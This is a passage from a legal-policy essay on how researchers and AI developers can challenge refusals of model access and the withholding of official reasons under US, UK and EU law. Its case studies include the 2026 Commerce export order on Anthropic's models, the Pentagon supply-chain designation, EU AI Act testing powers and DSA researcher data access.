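**In the United States**, the researcher would first need standing, the right to bring the case. This requires a concrete injury that the refusal caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Professional concern isn't enough. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion had no standing to challenge looser rules for a pill they didn't prescribe. Their organisations couldn't create standing by spending money on research and advocacy to oppose those rules, so the cost of the Swahili experiments probably wouldn't count as an injury.

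The researcher might have a stronger case for standing if the imagined statute gave the public a right to the test results, but it does not. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters could challenge an election regulator's refusal to act because it deprived them of information that they claimed the law entitled them to. Even if the researcher had standing, *Chaney* would still be an obstacle, because the statute allows the regulator to test but does not require it to.

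An explanation is the most realistic thing to ask for. The APA requires agencies to briefly state their grounds when they deny a written request made in connection with an agency proceeding. Marshall thought this requirement might have covered the prisoners' petition. But the regulator could respond that the researcher's letter never started a proceeding.

**In Britain**, the researcher would need a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Courts have often accepted that responsible campaigners with relevant expertise have one. In 1994 they let the World Development Movement, a pressure group, challenge British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. But in 2022 the High Court ruled that the Good Law Project, a campaign group, lacked standing to challenge government appointments. The researcher has specialist knowledge and made the original request, so would have a reasonable chance of being granted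 standing. The researcher would also have to sue promptly, normally within three months.

The researcher could then argue under *Padfield* that the refusal defeated the purpose of the statute. Repeated experiments showing a serious danger would help, especially if nobody else could test the model. But the regulator might have hundreds of more urgent reports, and judges would be reluctant to rearrange its priorities. If the case went ahead, the regulator would have to explain candidly to the court how it had decided, so the researcher might learn the reasons even if they lost. If the researcher won, the court would normally tell the regulator to decide again rather than order it to test the model.

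**In the EU**, the researcher would probably fail for the same reasons as Star Fruit. The AI Office can choose whether to evaluate a model, and any measure it took would be addressed to the developer. The AI Act gives companies that build on general-purpose models, but not researchers, a right to complain to the AI Office. Such a company could at least argue that the AI Office owed it the careful examination and reasons that Automec received. The researcher could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate poor administration but can't overturn the refusal.

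Different facts could improve the researcher's chances:

| Change to the example | United States | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires a test when there is credible evidence of danger | Overcomes the presumption, but the researcher still needs standing | A court could order the test | The AI Office has a duty, but the researcher probably still can't enforce it |
| The regulator wrongly replies that it has no power to test | *Chaney* left this open; Brennan thought courts could review it | A court can correct the mistake | An error of law, if the researcher can sue |
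| The regulator refused because the researcher had criticised it | A possible constitutional claim | An unlawful use of the power | A misuse of powers, if the researcher can sue and has objective evidence |
| The model has already injured the person who makes the request | Standing is more likely, but *Chaney* still applies | Standing is very likely | Probably no change, because many users face the same risk |

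Retaliation would be especially hard to prove because the regulator's email gives no reason. Automec alleged that the Commission was really trying to protect BMW but had no concrete evidence, and the court rejected the claim. Marshall raised this difficulty in *Chaney*, arguing that if courts may review a refusal that results from a bribe or a grudge, they have to ask for the agency's reasons before they can know whether the presumption applies.

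## Secret criteria and missing reasons

An unexplained refusal is hard to challenge even where courts are willing to review it. A British judge might hear the Swahili researcher's case, but the researcher would have to start by arguing against reasons the regulator hadn't disclosed. An American court following *Heckler v. Chaney* would probably not hear the case, even if the researcher knew all the regulator's reasons.

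Usually only legislators can make an unreviewable decision reviewable. Hidden grounds are easier to remedy, because judges can order officials to disclose them. Sometimes the public can read the reasons for a decision that no court will review.

### Rules that applicants can't see

In the 1960s the New York City Housing Authority received about 90,000 applications a year for public housing and had room for about 10,000 families. Thirty-one applicants sued. They alleged that the authority didn't process applications in order or by any other reasonable system, and let them lapse after two years. They also alleged that it didn't make its rules available or tell applicants when it had found them ineligible.

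In *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), a federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, required the authority to choose tenants by "ascertainable standards". The court called uncontrolled discretion in so large a programme "an intolerable invitation to abuse". If too many families met the standards, the authority had to choose among them in some reasonable way, such as by lot or in order of application.

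The authority could still set almost any sensible standards, as long as applicants could find out what they were. A government agency that rationed access to an AI model could meet the same requirement just as easily. But later law has weakened *Holmes* somewhat. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person who merely hopes for a benefit has no property right in it, and later courts have often rejected applicants' claims on that ground. *Holmes* also binds only governments, so it wouldn't help someone refused by OpenAI or Anthropic.

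The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) doesn't require any such right. The retailer Sears, Roebuck used it to ask how the National Labor Relations Board's General Counsel decided which complaints about unfair labour practices to prosecute. The General Counsel's office had explained its decisions in internal memoranda, which it wouldn't release. Complainants couldn't go to court to challenge a decision not to prosecute.

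In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the General Counsel's office had to release memoranda explaining why it would not prosecute, because those memoranda ended the case. It could withhold memoranda recommending prosecution, because they were lawyers' preparation for a trial. Congress had wanted to stop agencies from accumulating "secret law", rules that officials follow but the public can't read. A complainant could therefore learn why the General Counsel had rejected a complaint, even though no judge could reverse the rejection.

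The Court added that FOIA doesn't make agencies write explanations they wouldn't otherwise have to write. An official who decides by telephone leaves few records to disclose. Agencies can also withhold classified material, trade secrets and some law-enforcement records. The law-enforcement exemption covers investigative techniques, and guidelines whose release could reasonably be expected to help people evade the law.

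Suppose an AI regulator has two unpublished guidelines. Under one, staff must ignore any fault that fewer than three people have reported. Under the other, they must reject requests from people without a university post. A developer that knew about the first could settle quietly with the first two complainants, so the regulator has a fair argument for withholding it. Knowing about the second seems unlikely to help anyone break the law.

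Agencies sometimes publish one policy and follow another. Between 2006 and 2008, Britain's Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered deporting them, but officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that this was unlawful. Lord Dyson said people must be able to learn enough about the policy to make "informed and meaningful representations" before officials decide.

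He accepted that the government needn't publish every detail, and that there might be compelling reasons, such as national security, to keep some policies secret. The two detainees who brought the case received only £1 each in damages, because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy anyway.

### When the evidence is secret

Governments have the strongest case for withholding reasons when disclosure could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Two American courts considered this problem in 2014, and both required the government to disclose more than it had offered.

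*Latif v. Holder* concerned thirteen US citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had refused to let board. When they complained to the government, it sent letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the no-fly list. A federal court in Oregon ruled that the government had to tell them whether they were on the list, give them reasons specific enough to answer, and let them submit evidence. If the reasons were classified, the government could provide an unclassified summary or show the material to a lawyer with security clearance. If even that would endanger security in a particular case, it could withhold more.

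Four months later the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list. They had spent more than four years in court trying to find this out. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court upheld the government's revised procedure, although some of those still on the list hadn't been given all the reasons they were on it.

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. President Obama ordered it to sell them on the recommendation of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments. Neither showed the company the evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut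 it. The president could then have ordered the sale again.

The plaintiffs in both cases had lost something they already had, either the ability to fly or property they had bought. A researcher asking for access to a model for the first time has lost nothing comparable, so they would struggle to rely on either case.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for selected partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The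 order led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect without public consultation. Commerce had regularly sent them about chip sales to China, and the government doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that other departments hadn't reviewed Lutnick's letter and didn't have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

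Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the suspected jailbreak. Anthropic also said it had reviewed a report that it "believed" was the basis for the order, which means it was partly guessing at the case against it.

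The public learned the order's legal basis on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. Commerce had cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. But Commerce applied the order to people of every foreign nationality and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it feared, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

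It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software generally does not count as one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible but called the letter "standardless".

Officials and the press supplied several other explanations:

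- David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model.
- Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.
- One report, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with it, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*.

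All of these could be true, but each would have required a different response from Anthropic. It could have improved its safeguards if those were the worry, or checked its users better if the worry was Chinese access. Neither would have helped if an official's real reason was hostility to the company. Some observers suspected hostility because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, but the blacklisting doesn't prove why Commerce acted.

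Anthropic also didn't know what standard it had to meet. Hoefer describes two that a government might use. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker public models could reproduce the results in the report, which would be close to decisive under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. Commerce hadn't published a rule adopting either.

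### Trusted partners and approved customers

On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. In a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he said appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers. OpenAI was under no known export order. It said it didn't want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

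| Date | Decision | Who could use the model | Official or company explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, once Anthropic had switched them off | National security, without specific details in the letter |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed partners from the Mythos 5 controls | More than 100 US institutions | Appropriate safeguards were in place |
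| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request | About 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name | A short-term step towards wider release |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws all the June controls | Everyone for Fable 5, from 1 July; selected US organisations for Mythos 5 | A new evaluation of the risk of diversion |

The figure of more than 100 comes from *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), which reported that the group included major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described the group as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This suggests a criterion, but a regional hospital that wanted Mythos to check its own systems still wouldn't know whether it was left out because it was too small, because Anthropic had not proposed it, or because an official had struck it off the list.

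For Sol, even the government's role was unclear. O'Brien reported that the administration had approved the customers. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said only that the company had shared their participation with the government. The difference matters because an official who can remove names from a list has much more influence than one who only receives it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

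Commerce also kept the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 blocked for four days after releasing Mythos 5 to the listed partners. This may have been reasonable, since officials can vet a hundred institutions more easily than the general public. But Mayer Brown notes that the 26 June letter didn't address an exemption for Fable.

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, also attributed the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks proactively.

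Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including earlier government access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also says that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is unclear how much the new safeguards and the promises each contributed to the decision, so another developer in the same position wouldn't know which to offer first.

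In July, Kessler gave developers a broader hint when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the supposedly voluntary path in the president's June order. A developer deciding whether to give the government early access to a model would be wise to take this into account.

### What a court could have done

Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary lawsuit against the June order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main rules on procedure and judicial review. Commerce therefore didn't have to consult the public first, and a court couldn't review whether the decision was arbitrary.

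The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the effect in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Several states had challenged a decision to move computer files for 3D-printed guns to the Commerce Department's looser export rules. The government can't be sued without its consent, which it normally gives through the APA. Since Congress had exempted these decisions from the APA, the court found them "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

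Two kinds of claim can still get past such a bar, as Lawfare explains in an analysis of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One is that an official acted wholly outside their statutory powers, or *ultra vires*. The other is that the official violated the Constitution, the kind of claim that survived in *Webster v. Doe*.

The argument that remote access isn't an export would fall under the first heading. It is a serious argument, but in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court limited these claims to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The Court added that such claims rarely succeed. Commerce could still win under that test even if a court thought it had misread the word "export".

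Anthropic's claim to fair procedure looks stronger. Like Ralls, it was an American company that had lost the use of something valuable. It could have asked for the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The government could have replied that the danger was too urgent for a hearing beforehand. That would justify acting first, but it wouldn't explain why the government couldn't give written reasons the following week. In practice, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials over the next two weeks, so it got something like the process in *Ralls* through negotiation.

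Others affected by the order had fewer legal options. Foreign organisations outside the United States generally have no rights under its Constitution, which would rule out a constitutional claim by UK AISI. The regional hospital could cite *Holmes*, but it had no existing right to use Mythos. It could file a FOIA request for the criteria behind the annex, but the Export Control Reform Act has its own confidentiality rule for licensing records, and Commerce may never have written any criteria down.

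A British court applying *Lumba* might have asked whether the administration had announced a voluntary system on 2 June while secretly planning a compulsory one. The June letter alone wouldn't prove that, because officials may have been reacting to new information. The national security exception could also have protected some of their criteria.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The American company, which had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, filed a complaint on 23 June asking a court in Washington to annul the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion would have found it harder than Anthropic to claim a constitutional right to a hearing, because Commerce had addressed the order to Anthropic. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court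 Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that people whom a government decision harms only indirectly generally have no right to a hearing about it.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. Anthropic never sued over the order and cooperated with the government instead, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). This was probably sensible, since the controls lasted 18 days, while Anthropic's lawsuit in California against the Pentagon took more than five months to reach judgment. But as a result, no court has decided whether Commerce may impose such controls again.

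### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon dispute began with a contract under which the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a risk to the military supply chain. Formal notices under two statutes followed within days, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

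Anthropic won in California on 27 August. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that it had written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government stopped defending the claim.

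This is a good practical argument for giving reasons early. If officials had shown Anthropic the memorandum before acting on it, the company could have pointed out the mistake. The court, citing *Ralls* and similar cases, held that without real urgency the government had to notify Anthropic, disclose its unclassified material and allow a written reply. The need for secrecy did not prevent this, since the government later filed the whole record publicly.

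The court also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company's position in a contract negotiation didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and permanently blocked the designation. But it rejected the company's separate *ultra vires* claim, so Anthropic would probably have lost much of the case if Congress had excluded ordinary review, as it did for export controls.

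The second designation rested on a procurement law that lets a company seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). That court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read this law more broadly, to cover a supplier that might limit the Pentagon's use of a product, even with good intentions. It had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the other law (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

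The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

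The two courts also disagreed about how much it mattered that Anthropic had no chance to respond. The California court refused to assume that a response would have been futile. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit majority treated the procedural failures as harmless because an earlier response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If other courts adopt this approach, officials who have clearly made up their minds will risk less by withholding their reasons than officials who are still open to persuasion.

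## Laws that require access, answers or reasons

In June 2026 Anthropic had to guess at part of the government's case against its models, because export-control law gave it no clear right to an explanation. Other laws limit how a company or an official can respond to a request, and can remove up to four choices: whether to give any outsider access, who gets it, on what terms, and whether to explain a refusal.

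A company that keeps even one of these choices may still be able to avoid a tester it doesn't want. For example, if it must hire an auditor every year but can pick any competent firm, it never has to give access to its harshest critic.

| Law or code | Must the company admit anyone? | Who chooses the outsider? | Who sets the terms? | Does a rejected outsider get reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission decides to test a model | The Commission | The Commission | The company has no right to reject one |
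| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Usually | The company | The company, above a minimum | No, but the AI Office gets an explanation |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (large platforms only) | Yes, once a regulator approves the research | A national regulator | The regulator, after hearing the platform | Yes, from the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Probably the company | Probably the company and the auditor | Apparently not |
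| California SB 813 | No | The company; the state decides who is officially designated | The company and the evaluator | Not from the company |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The company, from up to five that the state approves | The company and the evaluator, under state standards | Not from the company |

### The AI Office's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information the Commission needs to check the developer's compliance. The Commission must tell the developer why it is making the request, what it wants and by when (European Commission, *Article 91*).

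The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office test the model itself, either to check compliance when the developer's answers proved insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before it tests, and the Commission must give the developer reasons when it demands access.

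The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a slow connection doesn't spoil the tests, and make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. As written, these powers are close to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised and that OpenAI's evaluators say they didn't get.

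The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally finds them through a public call that states the selection criteria, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer can object to an expert only for failing the legal criteria, such as independence, so it can't veto someone merely for being a critic.

The independence test could cause trouble, though, because the Commission has to consider any contract the expert had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have agreements with OpenAI. Applying the test strictly would exclude some of the people with the most experience of working inside these companies, but applying it loosely would give developers grounds to object.

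Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer risks a fine if it ignores a request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. Refusing access to a model carries the same risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In urgent cases, if a developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can also keep its model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

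Developers have substantial procedural rights. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must disclose its preliminary findings and the documents cited in them, with confidential material removed, and give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The Commission didn't publish a list of the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après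 une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 companies had received questions on copyright. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

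The European Commission's requests were titled "Simple request for information", which understates their legal force. A company does not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but Article 91 of the Act requires developers to answer questions about their models.

The safety questions covered the access that companies give outside evaluators and what the companies do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. Virkkunen said that the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work. So a regulator is now collecting information about screening decisions, which evaluators who were refused can't get themselves. But the companies' answers aren't public, so an evaluator can't correct a misleading account of why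 it was turned away.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their recent incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the office was still analysing the companies' replies to the first round. She added that the Commission always starts with requests for information but can go on to investigate.

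The Commission had not announced any model tests under Article 92 by the end of November. Several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

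This criticism seems fair, since a written question can't reveal a fault that the developer hasn't noticed. But four months is not long for a new regulator, and the AI Office may not have the staff to test frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice recommended in 2025 that the office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. The Commission did not plan to create the EU's own mechanism for testing advanced models until 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas*.

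An evaluator that a developer has turned away has no good way to complain. Help Net Security describes three channels that the AI Office opened in August:

- The public complaints tool covers AI systems but not the duties of model developers.
- The channel for "downstream providers" does cover those duties, but only companies that build products on someone else's model can use it.
- The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. An evaluator under contract might qualify, but one that never got a contract probably wouldn't.

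The evaluator could still write to the AI Office or the scientific panel, but neither would have to act. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings, however, the Commission must hear the provider's views before closing the proceedings without a decision on a fine or other penalty.

### The code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". This is looser than what Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon, which was that the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them. The firm requirement for outside testers comes from the code of practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

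With two exceptions, companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each systemic risk before they release a model. The code singles out four such risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's scores on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk must be no more than negligibly higher than the reference model's. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any change that would materially raise the risk.

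This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but the company makes the comparison itself. The reference model can also be one that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. This loophole matters less every month because new frontier models are much more capable than models from that time.

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but can't appoint any. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. If it still can't appoint any, it can go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

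The company decides who is qualified to test its models. The code's criteria are expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, good information security and a promise to protect confidential information. A company could set its security requirements so high that no small nonprofit would meet them. The company would struggle to claim that nobody is qualified to test for loss of control, because METR and Apollo are well known. The claim would be more believable for biological weapons, where an evaluator may need a rare combination of skills and secure facilities.

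In its report to the AI Office, a company has to explain its choice of outside evaluator or justify not using one. This makes it harder to invent an excuse, but an evaluator that the company passed over has no right to see the explanation.

The rules for testing after release are more favorable to researchers. Companies must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Companies must also publish their criteria for assessing applications. They promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators over their testing or publications, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing personal data or endangering the public.

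This amounts to a conditional safe harbour of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. Companies also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless circumstances are exceptional, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the danger. The code sets no such limit for evaluators who test before release, when a developer has the most to lose from a bad result.

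"Adequate" could still mean two evaluators or two hundred. The company must publish its criteria, but the code doesn't require it to tell applicants how it applied them or to hear appeals. An applicant who was refused despite meeting every criterion could report this to the AI Office but couldn't have the decision changed.

The AI Office is still working out what some of these rules should mean. It held a call in June for experts to discuss how independent and how qualified evaluators need to be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). A second Commission *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators. Its questions are how to resolve disputes over scope, on what grounds a company might redact a report, and whether evaluators should be able to publish what access the company refused. OpenAI and its evaluators have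 been arguing over much the same questions without a regulator's involvement.

### How researchers get data from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best working model of a law that has someone other than the company decide requests for access. It covers online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data from these very large services to study systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections.

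Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether a video app recommends more extreme dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched one. Only the app's operator has records of what the app recommended to whom.

1. The psychologist applies to the digital services coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland. The Dutch coordinator can make an initial assessment, but the Irish one decides.
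2. The application has to meet conditions that anyone can read in the Act. The psychologist must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The data and the time requested must also be "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research, a condition that Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing for AI evaluation.
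3. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a reasoned request for the data, with a deadline. If it doesn't, it has to give the psychologist its reasons.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. For example, it might let the psychologist analyse the records on a secure server without downloading them.
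5. The coordinator rules on the proposed changes within another 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation.
6. The platform provides the data, and the psychologist does the research and publishes it. The coordinator can end the access if the psychologist stops meeting the conditions, but must hear the psychologist's side first.

If the platform refuses to comply, regulators can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If the coordinator rejects the application, the psychologist can challenge the decision in the national courts, although a lawsuit in Ireland would be expensive for a Dutch academic. The courts can compare the stated reasons with the published conditions.

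### Results so far, and the fine against X

Researchers have been able to use this procedure only since October 2025, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Most enforcement so far concerns a different part of Article 40, which entitles researchers to data already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Platforms handle applications for this data themselves, and no coordinator has to approve the researcher first.

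In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three violations of the DSA. For one of them, the Commission found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. X has challenged the fine in court. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

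The case against X took almost two years from the opening of formal proceedings to the fine, too long for a researcher who wanted to study an election during that time. But the case also supports involving a coordinator, because the Commission found that X obstructed researchers when it screened them itself, even though the law already required it to give them access.

### What would carry over to AI models

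Much of the procedure would suit AI companies equally well, because it does not depend on the company running a social network. A law could set out the conditions for access, let a regulator decide who meets them, and require reasons for a rejection. It could also limit the grounds on which a developer may object and require the developer to propose an alternative.

The timing would have to change, because eighty working days is 16 weeks and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 12 weeks after Mythos 5. If a researcher had applied to test Mythos 5 on its release day, the decision could have come four weeks after Mythos 5.1. Article 40 also has no equivalent of pre-release access, because its duties apply to a platform only once it has a huge audience.

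The material the researcher receives also differs. Leaked records of recommended videos can invade people's privacy, but a model without safeguards might help someone hack a bank. The regulator would have to judge whether an applicant could run a dangerous model safely, which takes more technical knowledge than reviewing a data protection plan. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators and their staff, along with controlled environments that restrict what they can copy.

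Objections based on trade secrets would probably be far more common, too, because so much of what evaluators need is commercially sensitive. Kalkar and colleagues would send such disputes to an arbitration authority whose decision would bind both sides. If the evaluator still couldn't see something, its report would have to state what it couldn't assess as a result.

The condition on commercial independence would also need rewriting. It works for university researchers, but a specialist testing firm that earns its income from developers' contracts might not meet it.

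Article 40 may already allow some limited research on AI systems. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is built into X, so a researcher could probably use Article 40 to study its public replies there. That wouldn't help anyone test the underlying model before release.

In a strategy published in July 2026, the Commission accepted that developers may have security reasons to restrict their strongest models, but complained that they usually aren't open about their criteria. According to Swissinfo, it said that it and ENISA would draw up criteria for when companies should give EU institutions, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure access to these models. These groups mostly want the models for their own security work, so independent researchers may gain little from the plan.

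### State laws in America

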